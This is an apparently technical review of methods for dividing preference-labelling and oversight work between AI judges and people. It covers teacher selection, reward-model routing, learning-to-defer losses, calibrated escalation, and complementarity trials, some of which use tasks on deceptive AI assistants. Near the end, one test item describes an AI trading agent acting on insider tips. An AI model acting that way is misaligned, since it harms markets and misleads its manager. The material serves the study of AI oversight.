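If a labeller with β = 1 judges 100 pairs of each kind, they will choose the better answer about 73 times for one kind and 95 times for the other. These rates indicate the size of each gap. A labeller with β = 50 chooses the better answer every time for both kinds, so the two gaps look the same.

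*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a selection rule. Its algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Before each question, it calculates for each labeller how much error would remain, on average, after their answer, and asks the one who would leave the least. The rule is greedy, meaning it looks only one answer ahead.

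A test of the rule used simulated restaurant recommendations, with three features per restaurant and 21 labellers whose known β values ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, the rule produced a better estimate of the reward function than always asking the most rational labeller or asking one at random. It first selected highly rational labellers, whose answers quickly show which restaurant is better. As the estimate became more certain, it selected less rational ones, whose mistakes helped to show how much better that restaurant is.

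How unreliable should the labeller be? A formula in Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes it possible to work this out. One choice carries information about the size of the gap equal to β² × P × (1 − P), where P is the labeller's chance of choosing the better answer. For any given pair, this is highest when P is about 92%:

| Chance of choosing the better answer | Information about the gap, as a share of the maximum |
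|---|---|
| 60% | 9% |
| 75% | 52% |
| 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 48% |
| 99.9% | 11% |

A specialist who is right 90% of the time is therefore close to ideal, and an outsider who is right 60% of the time supplies less than a tenth as much information. Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational labeller isn't always the most informative, and conclude that people from other fields could usefully judge legal questions alongside lawyers. The figures above support that conclusion only for questions that lawyers almost always get right.

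The argument also requires that labellers make mistakes less often as the gap grows, at a rate the developer knows. If someone clicks the wrong button on 5% of all pairs, or always prefers the longer answer, their mistakes carry no information about the gap. The size of the gap matters only for training a reward model. When the developer just needs to know which answer is better, as in the running project, the more accurate labeller is the better choice at the same price.

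Liu and colleagues choose the comparison and the labeller together, and give each labeller a separate β for each topic. At each step, they pick the combination that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, which records how precisely the data determine each part of the reward function. This spreads the questions across features that are still poorly understood. In a simulation with 20 labellers, five topics and 1,000 labels, the average error in the reward function was 1.25, compared with 1.48 when they chose only the comparisons this way, 2.16 when they chose only the labellers this way, and 3.30 when they chose both at random.

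The improvement on real data was much smaller. Liu and colleagues took comparisons from PRISM, a public set of chatbot ratings, and sorted the people into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They trained reward models on up to 5,000 comparisons and used each model to pick the best of two to four responses. With joint selection, the chosen responses averaged a human rating of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for random selection. When the method selected 100 comparisons at a time instead of 50, the difference fell to half a point. Many PRISM ratings are matters of taste, so a low β may reflect a group's unusual tastes rather than its mistakes.

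### Deciding when to ask as well as whom

These methods all assume that the developer will buy another label. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also addresses whether a label is worth its cost. In its model, the hidden utility bandit, an AI system can at each step either act and earn a utility that it can't observe, or pay a labeller to compare two outcomes.

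The main test is a system that recommends conferences to a doctoral student. The conferences publish different mixes of application, benchmark and theory papers, and the system doesn't know which type is most relevant to the student. Each day, it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper. The professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Asking a professor has no penalty beyond losing that day's recommendation.

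Freedman and colleagues propose active teacher selection, which maintains probabilities for the possible utilities and the possible mixes of papers. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total utility. This extends Barnett and colleagues' greedy rule to several steps ahead. Asking takes a day that could have been spent recommending, so it is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to add more utility to later recommendations than that day would have produced.

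Over 1,000 steps on each of 20 versions of the task, active teacher selection earned more than methods that gathered information for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped asking. Choosing the professor was essential, because when the system chose only when to ask and a random professor answered, it usually failed to identify the best conference. The comparison with the fixed schedules is less fair because those methods always used the middle professor, who in the paper's example picks the most relevant type over the least relevant one only 52% of the time.

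In another simulation, the labellers were three kinds of COVID-19 test, costing from $1.20 to $62, instead of professors. The aim was to find the better of two vaccines while keeping infections low. Active teacher selection found the better vaccine with few tests. A policy that assigned treatments at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial because it saved the cost of the tests, but it did not identify the better vaccine.

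Active teacher selection requires each labeller's β. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate the ratios between these values by having the labellers judge the same pair repeatedly. If one chooses the better answer 90% of the time and another 60%, the first has a β about 5.4 times as high (ln 9 / ln 1.5). In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25, which is small enough to tell an expert from a guesser but too large to rank two similar specialists.

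The calculation is practical for three types of paper and a short list of possible utilities. For a reward model built on a neural network, the developer would have to approximate the probabilities. The method also assumes that all labellers share the same utilities, so the developer has to remove questions of taste first.

### Choosing a reward model for each pair

Items are easier to assign to AI labellers than to people, because a developer can cheaply run all the AI labellers on the same items and record which ones are right. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2026) do this with four small reward models. While a language model is in training, their system, BayesianRouter, picks one of the four to label each pair, so only one has to run per pair.

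BayesianRouter balances exploration and exploitation with Thompson sampling, which draws at random from the plausible values of each judge's accuracy. Suppose one AI judge has been right on 8 items out of 10 and another on 2 out of 3. If every accuracy was equally likely at the start, the plausible values now average 75% for the first judge and 60% for the second, with a wider spread for the second. For each new item, the method draws one value per judge and uses the judge with the higher draw. The second judge has about a 27% chance of getting the next item, and its answers can reveal whether it is more accurate than its record suggests. If it keeps making mistakes, that chance falls.

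BayesianRouter makes these estimates depend on the content of the pair:

1. A small language model converts the prompt and both answers into a list of numbers.
2. Before training starts, the router learns a set of weights for each reward model from 50,402 pairs with human labels, based on which reward models agreed with the humans.
3. For each new pair, the router draws weights for every reward model from a distribution centred on what it has learned so far. It combines them with the pair's numbers and picks the reward model with the highest result.
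4. The chosen reward model labels the pair, the language model trains on that label, and the router updates the weights of the reward model it used.

Nobody checks the labels in the last step, so the router uses the training loss to assess them. It rates a reward model higher when the language model fits that reward model's labels easily. This could favour a reward model whose labels simply match what the language model already does. Wu and Lu argue that the loss on such labels would soon rise as training changed the language model's answers, and that good reward models are more consistent.

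They measured how often the labels were right on human-labelled pairs from two sources. One was the test portion of a dataset on which the router had trained, and the other was new to it:

| How the labels were chosen | Familiar source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| Majority vote of all four | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| Router trained on human labels | 90.3% | 87.9% |
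| Router with updates from training loss only | – | 85.7% |
| Router with both | – | 88.2% |

Wu and Lu left out pairs that all four reward models got wrong, so an oracle router would score 100% in both columns. On the familiar source, the router beat the best single reward model by nine points. On the new source, it led by 8 pairs out of 2,939, and updating it during training increased the lead to 17. With the updates alone, the router was less accurate than the best single reward model.

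Language models trained with the full router still did slightly better than those trained with any single reward model. On maths word problems, for example, they answered 75.7% correctly, against 74.5% for the best alternative. But most of the router's accuracy came from human labels on similar material. So a developer choosing between AI judges for medicine, law and programming should train the router on a sample from each field, labelled by specialists, before relying on any feedback from the training run.

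## Training a model to decide when to hand over to a person

BayesianRouter only chooses between reward models, but a developer can also let an AI judge settle most pairs and pass the rest to people. The simplest way to divide the work is to accept the judge's answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, such as 70%. Machine-learning researchers call this rejection learning, and work on it goes back to the 1950s.

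A threshold like this doesn't depend on who receives the rejected pairs. In the running project, even if the threshold sent specialists exactly the hardest 2,000 pairs, the developer could pay $60,000 and gain nothing, because a specialist from the wrong field does no better on them than the AI judge. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects skin cancer and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. A threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is wrong about them even more often, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

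### The optimal rule

A better rule compares the person and the machine on the item at hand:

defer if P(person is right about this item) − c > P(machine is right about this item)

Here c is the penalty for asking the person, in the same units as the chance of being right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that no other rule leads to fewer wrong final answers when c is zero, and their analysis also covers a nonzero c. Madras and colleagues show that a confidence threshold is the special case in which the person does equally well on every item.

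To turn a specialist's $30 fee into a value of c, the developer has to decide what a right label is worth. If it's worth $200, c is 30/200 = 0.15. On the hardest pairs, a matching specialist then scores 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 against the AI judge's 0.60, so the rule defers. On the easier pairs, 0.75 is below the judge's 0.85, so the judge's answer stands. If a right label is worth less than $100, the rule defers no pairs, and if it's worth more than $600, every pair goes to a specialist.

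The developer also has to find the hard pairs. Suppose there is money for 2,000 deferrals, all to specialists in the right field. Running the AI judge on all 10,000 pairs first costs $200, so the total with deferrals is $60,200:

| Which 2,000 pairs go to specialists | Right labels | Accuracy | Cost of each extra right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the hardest | 8,600 | 86% | $100 |
| Half from the hardest, half from the easier ones | 8,350 | 83.5% | $171 |
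| Picked at random | 8,200 | 82% | $300 |
| None | 8,000 | 80% | – |

Each hard pair that reaches a specialist adds 0.30 right labels on average, and each easier pair adds only 0.05.

### A loss function with an extra answer

Madras and colleagues used the term "learning to defer" for training a model to improve the whole system's accuracy instead of its own. Their model learns to predict and to defer at the same time, and training scores the final answer, whether it comes from the model or the person. Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of this on photographs, and the model learned never to defer. Its training loss fell towards zero while the person's stayed the same, so answering always scored better than deferring.

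Their alternative treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For a pair of responses, the model produces three scores, g(first), g(second) and g(defer), and converts them into shares that add up to 1:

s(k) = e^g(k) / (e^g(first) + e^g(second) + e^g(defer))

For each training item, the loss is

−ln s(right answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × ln s(defer)

The first term is the usual loss for a model that predicts answers, and it pushes up the share of the right answer. The second pushes up the share of "defer", but only on items that the person labelled correctly. On those items the two terms compete, because the shares have a fixed total. When the loss is at its minimum, each choice's share is proportional to its chance of being right. For example, if the first answer in a hard pair has a 60% chance of being better and the specialist has a 90% chance of being right, the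 shares are 0.6/1.9, 0.4/1.9 and 0.9/1.9, or 32%, 21% and 47%. The model takes the option with the largest share, so it defers.

If deferring carries a penalty c, each option's log term is weighted by the highest penalty among the options minus that option's own penalty. When c = 0.15 and the person was right, the penalties are 0 for the right answer, 0.15 for deferring and 1 for a wrong answer, so the weights are 1, 0.85 and 0. If the person was wrong, the penalty for deferring is 1.15, the highest of any option, so deferring gets no weight.

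A developer could instead train two models separately, one to answer and one to predict whether the person will be right, and compare their confidence. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this also produces the optimal rule. But a limited model does better with joint training, because it can neglect the items that the person handles well and concentrate on the others. Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 tasks in which a simple model couldn't fit two groups of items at once and the person was good at one of them. Joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. On photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated person who knew five of them, joint training led by 7.8 points with 2,000 training images. With the full set of 50,000, its lead averaged about one point across people of varying skill.

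Someone who rents an AI judge usually can't retrain it, so they can't get this advantage. The judge is then one more labeller with fixed skills, and only the router learns. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) call this the two-stage setting.

### Choosing between several people

When several people are available, the model should defer to the person most likely to be right about the item if that person's chance of being right, minus the cost of deferring, is higher than its own. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) adapted the loss by adding a separate "defer" option for each person, with a log term that counts only on items that person got right. They call this the softmax version, after the formula that turns scores into probabilities.

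The shares also give an estimate of each person's chance of being right:

P(person j is right) = s(j) / (1 − the sum of s over all the people)

Each person's estimated chance of being right is their share divided by the combined share of the two answers, so a mistake about one person can distort everyone's estimate. Suppose a doctor has a 90% chance of being right about a medical pair, and a lawyer and a programmer each have a 60% chance. Their shares should be 29.0%, 19.4% and 19.4%, which leaves 32.3% for the two answers, and 29.0/32.3 gives the doctor's 90%. If the router makes the lawyer's share 5 points too high and the answers' share 5 points too low, the estimates become 89% for the lawyer, 71% for the programmer and 107% for the doctor, which is not a possible probability.

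The one-versus-all version avoids this by making a separate yes-or-no prediction for each person:

P(person j is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(j)))

The loss for each person is ln(1 + e^(−g(j))) when they were right and ln(1 + e^g(j)) when they were wrong. No estimate can exceed 100%, and an error in the lawyer's score doesn't enter the formula for the doctor.

Verma and colleagues compared the two versions' calibration, meaning how closely their estimated chances of being right match the actual rates. In simulations with 4 to 20 identical people, the estimates were off by about 4.5 percentage points in the softmax version and 2 in the one-versus-all version. With 20 people, though, the softmax version gave more accurate final answers. On photographs of skin lesions and galaxies, the softmax system, but not the one-versus-all system, became less accurate than the machine alone as the researchers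 added people, even though each new person was better than the last. The people in all these tests were simulated.

When extra opinions cost little, the router can ask several people and take a majority vote. Verma and colleagues choose the group by conformal inference, which uses held-out data to set a cut-off with a known error rate on new items of the same kind. The basic procedure is:

1. On each held-out item, rank the people by their estimated chance of being right.
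2. Add up these chances from the top until the total includes everyone who was in fact right.
3. Set the cut-off at a level that 90% of these totals don't exceed, with a small correction for sample size.
4. On a new item, add people from the top of the ranking until the running total passes the cut-off.

The procedure aims to pick a group that includes the best person for the item at least 90% of the time. In tests with ten simulated people, it picked groups that were too large, especially when the weaker people sometimes guessed right. A second version, which marks down people with low estimates, picked almost exactly the right number of people. When only one or two of the ten were reliable on an item, majority votes by the groups this version picked were about 90% accurate, compared with less than 80% for votes by the five highest-ranked people. With three or more reliable people, there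 was no difference, because three people are a majority of five.

At $30 per specialist, the project in the running example could seldom afford such a group. The 90% is also an average over all items, so if the three fields are equally common, the group could include the best person for every medical and programming pair but for only 70% of the legal pairs.

### What the consistency proofs guarantee

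The developer wants to minimise the number of wrong final answers, but that count jumps from one whole number to the next, so it gives training no slope to follow. The losses above are smooth substitutes. Consistency proofs show when minimising the substitute also minimises the mistakes, and they come in three kinds:

| Guarantee | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Bayes-consistency | With unlimited data and a model that can represent any rule, minimising the loss gives the optimal rule |
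| H-consistency bound | Within a given family of models H, a router whose loss is close to the family's minimum also has an error rate close to the family's best |
| Realizable H-consistency | If some router in the family never leads to a wrong answer, minimising the loss finds such a router |

The losses of Mozannar and Sontag and those of Verma and colleagues have the first property. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proved bounds of the second kind for a broad set of losses that includes the softmax version. These bounds include a correction, the minimizability gap, for how much the family loses by having to use one model for all items. The 2023 losses lack the third property. Two years later, Mao and colleagues introduced new losses that have it, including one that has all three properties when the machine and the router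 learn together.

These guarantees are weaker than they may sound. For the softmax loss, if the gap is zero, the 2023 bound on the extra error rate is

√2 × (n + 1) × √ε

where n is the number of people and ε is how far the loss is above its minimum. With three people and ε = 0.01, the bound is 57 percentage points, which is no use to anyone. Bringing it down to 5.7 points takes an ε of 0.0001. The realizable guarantee applies only if a perfect router exists, and in the running project even specialists in their own field are wrong 10% of the time. The proofs also assume that new items resemble the training items.

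They also do not show that training will get near the minimum. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) found that a consistent loss can train badly. In the softmax version, each person who was right adds another log term, so an item that 20 people got right affects the scores with 21 times the weight of an item that nobody got right. In a test on photographs, with simulated people whose knowledge largely overlapped, the system's accuracy fell from 81.5% with 8 people to 71.2% with 32, although the machine alone was right 91% of the time.

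An earlier remedy was to reward only the highest-scoring person among those who were right. Rare specialists do badly under this rule because, when a specialist and a generalist are both right, only the one with the higher score is rewarded and training pushes the other's score down, so a small early lead can become permanent. Montreuil and colleagues instead keep the ordinary loss for the machine's answers and add a separate yes-or-no prediction for each person, averaged over the people. Their system stayed at about 92% for every pool size. The choice of loss mattered much less with labels from real crowd workers, where theirs reached 96.2% and four of the five alternatives were between 95.3% and 96.0%.

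### AI judging with a guaranteed rate of human agreement

Some methods don't model the person at all and only decide when to trust the AI judge. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), the developer sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method looks for a confidence threshold that meets it:

1. People label a calibration set, usually 500 pairs, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each pair.
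2. Starting from a strict threshold, the developer counts the pairs that pass it and the disagreements among them.
3. From these counts, the developer calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, using the binomial distribution.
4. The developer lowers the threshold until the upper limit goes above 10%, and keeps the last threshold that was within it.

If the developer wants to be 90% sure of meeting the target, and 200 pairs pass the threshold, the judge can disagree with people on at most 14 of them, or 7%. The margin allows for luck in the calibration set. When Jung and colleagues dropped it and accepted any threshold with less than 10% observed disagreement, GPT-4 met the target on summaries in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

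The number of pairs that pass depends on how well the judge's confidence separates good verdicts from bad ones. A language model's confidence tends to be higher than the rate at which people agree with its verdicts. Jung and colleagues therefore prompt the judge several times, each time with a few example preferences from a different annotator, and average the results. On one set of chat answers, this reduced GPT-4's average calibration error from 22 percentage points to 10. But examples with random labels reduced it to 11, so most of the improvement seems to come from varying the prompt rather than from imitating individual annotators.

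A pair that fails the first judge's threshold goes to a stronger and more expensive judge with its own threshold. If it fails every judge's threshold, it gets no verdict. With a target of 85% on chat answers, a cascade of three judges gave verdicts on 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of the splits. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, gave only 17.5% of those verdicts.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gets a confidence score from just two runs by showing the judge the answers in both orders. If the judge gives an answer a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, the average is 65%, so a preference for the first position shows up as uncertainty. At a 10% limit on errors, SCOPE kept 25% to 54% of the judges' verdicts on one benchmark and 59% to 98% on an easier one. It would accept up to 19 disagreements in 200, compared with 14 for Jung and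 colleagues' method above, because its guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, while theirs holds with 90% certainty for the developer's own set. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) evaluates uncertain pairs in a second mode before abstaining, which yields more verdicts under the same kind of guarantee as SCOPE's.

All these guarantees only cover agreement with the people who labelled the calibration set, and those people can be wrong. In the running project, even a perfect judge would agree with a single specialist only 90% of the time, so no threshold could guarantee 95% agreement. The guarantees also require the new pairs to resemble the calibration pairs. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of models and tested on answers from others, and still met the target in more than 90% of splits. They didn't test a change of subject, such as from programming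 to law.

The pairs without a verdict still need a label, and people find them harder too. In Jung and colleagues' chat data, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on these pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs that the judges settled. Some of the difference may reflect taste rather than difficulty. The thresholds only identify verdicts to distrust, so the developer still needs the optimal rule to decide whether a person is worth asking.

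### What the training data must contain

To learn the optimal rule, the router needs training data that records who gave each label, so that it includes how each person did on particular items. A fair comparison also requires people to judge the same items. Having a doctor, a lawyer and a programmer each label the same 500 pairs would cost $45,000. About 100 of those pairs would be hard, enough to measure the 30-point gap between the matching specialists and the AI judge to within about 6 points (one standard error). On the 400 easier pairs, the gap is 5 points and the standard error is about 2, so the router's estimate of the gap could easily be wrong.

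Training a model to hand over to a person doesn't require human labels for every example. Mozannar and Sontag had crowd workers' labels for 5,000 photographs and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when a worker would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in for the missing labels on the 50,000. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for separately trained models and 95.2% for an average worker alone. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method that uses EM to handle missing labels and can also limit each person's workload.

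People's skills must also stay roughly the same after training. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, found nine crowd workers who passed the attention checks but lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. They also cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. In simulations based on three real workers' accuracy curves, letting the deferral rule change over the session raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points. However, the router gets feedback on a person's accuracy only from the items it defers, so if it stops using a tired labeller, it has no data to show that they have recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also covers pools whose members change.

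Each training item needs a right answer that doesn't come from the person whose skill the router is learning. The photographs and tweets in most of these experiments came with answers, so they were easier to work with than the oversight tasks in later trials. In preference data, the specialist's label is often the only answer available. If the developer treats that label as the truth, the specialist is right on every training item by definition. The "defer" term then always counts, the router learns that specialists never make mistakes, and the optimal rule becomes a confidence threshold again. The developer can avoid this by looking up a drug dose or running the code, but a contract question with no reference answer would need at least two more lawyers, at $30 each, for every training pair.

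## What trials of routing between AI judges and people found

Most experiments on deferral used photographs or simulated people. But three studies from 2025 and 2026, all co-authored by Rishub Jain, gave the same judging tasks to language models and paid crowd workers, then tested whether a router could combine their answers. The aim was complementarity, meaning the combined system is right more often than the better of its two sources alone. The 2025 study achieved this on fact-checking, but the two 2026 studies, which covered a much wider range of tasks, mostly did not.

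### A gain on fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users and asked whether each was accurate. The reference answer for each sentence was the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. Each sentence also received an average of 5.5 ratings from a pool of 475 crowd workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies.

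The AI judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the crowd workers' majority vote was right on 80.6%. The router used the AI judge's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the crowd's majority vote otherwise. This raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The whole gain came from the 280 sentences that went to people:

| Sentences | AI judge right | Crowd majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,638 with confidence above 62% | 92% | 82% |
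| 280 with confidence of 62% or less | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

On those 280 sentences, the crowd was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI judge, a difference of about 30 sentences, or 1.6% of the full set. The crowd's accuracy was only 11 points lower on these sentences than on the rest, while the AI judge's was 32 points lower.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they tested it on, so 89.3% is probably a little too high. But routing also beat the AI judge at a range of other thresholds below 74%, so the result doesn't depend on using exactly 62%.

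### Evidence without a verdict

The AI judge had already searched the web to check the sentences it couldn't settle, so its findings might help the people who judged them next. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance, each with a separate group of crowd workers. Without help, individual workers were right 67.3% of the time on the 280 hard sentences. When they saw the search results and quoted evidence but no verdict, they were right 73.3% of the time. This was the only form of assistance that produced a statistically significant improvement. Accuracy was lowest, at 64.9%, in a debate format where workers saw one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate".

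On sentences the AI judge got right, evidence alone raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it got wrong, they scored 64.0% with evidence and 61.5% without, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding the judge's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the judge was right but, unlike evidence alone, significantly lowered it where the judge was wrong. Offering a bonus for accurate work didn't stop people from following wrong verdicts.

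Jain and colleagues then collected enough evidence-assisted ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people from all the earlier rounds could take part.

A later round supports that suspicion. Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing the hard sentences to people gave 90.3% accuracy without assistance and 90.5% with evidence, so the evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Showing people everything, including the verdict and its confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for people working alone. Routing still beat the AI judge in this round. A developer who tests an assistant on new labellers should therefore test it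 again once they have some experience.

### Opportunity and risk

A router can only gain from people on items where they are right and the AI is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two measures:

- **Opportunity (Ω):** the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong.
- **Risk (R):** the share of items that the AI gets right and people get wrong.

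A router's accuracy is then

AI accuracy + (the part of Ω it sends to people) − (the part of R it sends to people)

An oracle router, which picks a right answer whenever either source has one, sends people all of Ω and none of R. Its accuracy is the AI's plus Ω, and it beats the better single source by the smaller of Ω and R.

In the running project, the AI judge is right on 80% of pairs. Suppose it is paired with a crowd worker who is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. The opportunity, where only the worker is right, is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of pairs, and the risk, where only the judge is right, is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%. With a matching specialist, the opportunity is 18% and the risk is 8%. If the two sources tend to fail on the same items, opportunity and risk both shrink by the same amount.

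Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled nine datasets on factual questions, long documents, graduate-level science, reasoning puzzles and deceptive AI assistants. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and 420 crowd workers from Prolific supplied the human answers. They excluded one dataset from the routing tests because the model was right on 98% of it. On the 952 held-out items from the other eight, the model was right 68.9% of the time, the crowd majority 49.9%, and the best router 69.3%.

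That gain amounts to four items. By the study's estimate, an experiment of this size would detect an effect that small only about 5% of the time. Switching to people would help on 8.9% of items (the opportunity) and hurt on about 28% (the risk, calculated from the two accuracies), or about three items for every one it helped.

In a paper published in October 2026, Shi and colleagues looked for tasks where people could contribute more. They kept only datasets that had reliable reference answers and on which a screening model scored below 70%. The resulting 3,957 items cover tasks such as judging whether an AI's message is deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which statements about a culture are true. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers, with three people judging each item in each of three conditions.

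Majorities of three unassisted people were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), while the AI was right and the majority wrong on 15.5% (the risk). An oracle router, which picks the correct judgement whenever either is correct, would therefore reach 78.0%. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the AI, the opportunity was 13.2%, the risk 14.2% and the oracle's accuracy 76.6%.

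People also added more to either model than the other model did. Shi and colleagues correlated the sources' records of right and wrong answers, on a scale where independent records score 0 and identical ones score 1. The correlation was 0.41 between people and the models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. An oracle choosing between people and a model would be right on 78% to 79% of the held-out items, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between the two models. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. A developer who ranks labellers by accuracy alone could therefore miss the one who would correct the most mistakes.

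Even with a correlation of 0.41, people and Sonnet were often wrong on the same items. Both were wrong on 22% of all items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent.

### Why the routers missed most of the opportunity

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method, and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they kept the routing policy that did best on the test items, which biases the results in favour of routing. Even so, these policies averaged 0.3 points below using only the people or only the model, whichever was better.

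The comparison is strict because a developer may not know in advance whether people or the model will do better on a given dataset. Across all held-out items, the best router between Sonnet and unassisted people, which measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers, scored 68.0%, while Sonnet alone scored 67.0%. An oracle would have scored 79.1%, so the router gained about one of the twelve points available.

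Most of the policies relied on confidence, and Shi and colleagues rescaled the confidence scores to improve their calibration. But better calibration doesn't necessarily improve discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI judge reports 95% confidence on all of 100 items and is right on 70. Rescaling every score to 70% makes the judge perfectly calibrated, but the right and wrong answers still have the same score, so a router can't use the scores to choose which items to pass on. The usual rescaling methods change the scores but never reverse their order.

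A judge's confidence can also be calibrated across a mixture of tasks but far off on each one. Suppose a judge's confidence is 80% on every item, but it is right on 90% of programming pairs and 50% of an equal number of legal pairs. Rescaling its confidence to 70% matches its average accuracy, but leaves it 20 points too low on programming pairs and 20 points too high on legal pairs. In the real data, rescaling reduced the average calibration error to between 4 and 9 points across the pooled datasets, but the error stayed at 14 to 18 points within individual datasets.

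Confidence scores were only modestly good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve, here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the three people, where 0.5 is chance. Xu and colleagues found that the results differed sharply between tasks. The area under the curve for GPT-5-mini's confidence was about 0.81 on a mixed set of 191 low-confidence items, but about 0.50 on the 306 items about deceptive assistants. Rescaling cannot fix a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the same problem on prose without a reference answer, where every AI judge it tested was confident but close to chance.

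Sending the AI's mistakes to people may not fix them, because people may be wrong on the same items. When paired with Sonnet, one of Shi and colleagues' routers sent people 83 more questions than a simpler rule did. On these questions, people corrected 17 of Sonnet's errors but replaced 16 of its right answers with wrong ones, for a net gain of one correct answer.

The largest missed gains were on items where the model was consistently wrong. On the robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times to 39 unsafe instructions that people correctly refused, and the router kept Sonnet's answer each time. Across the three datasets on unsafe actions and deception, this router and two others that chose a source based on the question all missed the same 59% of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, only 3% to 4% were missed by all three.

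The question-reading routers used rules drawn from Xu and colleagues' results, such as sending people the questions that involved simple web searches or signs of social manipulation. Their average accuracy was about one point below the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. They let people correct more of the AI's mistakes than the confidence-based router did, but also overruled more of the AI's right answers. A learning-to-defer approach did no better overall. Shi and colleagues trained a router for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 794 questions with records of whether the model and individual people were right. The router beat both the model and the people on two of the eight datasets.

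### Assistance that passes on the model's mistakes

Shi and colleagues also tested two forms of assistance. In one, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without confidence scores. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the pattern of errors did:

| | People alone | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
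| Right where Sonnet was right | 76% | 84% |
| Right where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Accuracy of an oracle router | 78.0% | 72.4% |

The assisted people agreed with Sonnet more often, whether it was right or wrong. That made them less useful as a check on Sonnet and reduced what even a perfect router could achieve.

In the other form, Gemini split each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. People's overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, which cut the opportunity from 13.2% to 8.0%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would still adopt this assistant.

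In one item, for example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips. The reference answer was that the message wasn't deceptive, since it disclosed the tips, and all three people working alone agreed. Three others saw Sonnet's reasons for calling the message deceptive alongside an argument for the right answer. All three chose "deceptive", but they were less confident on average than the people who worked alone. Offering alternatives rarely helped on this dataset. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time.

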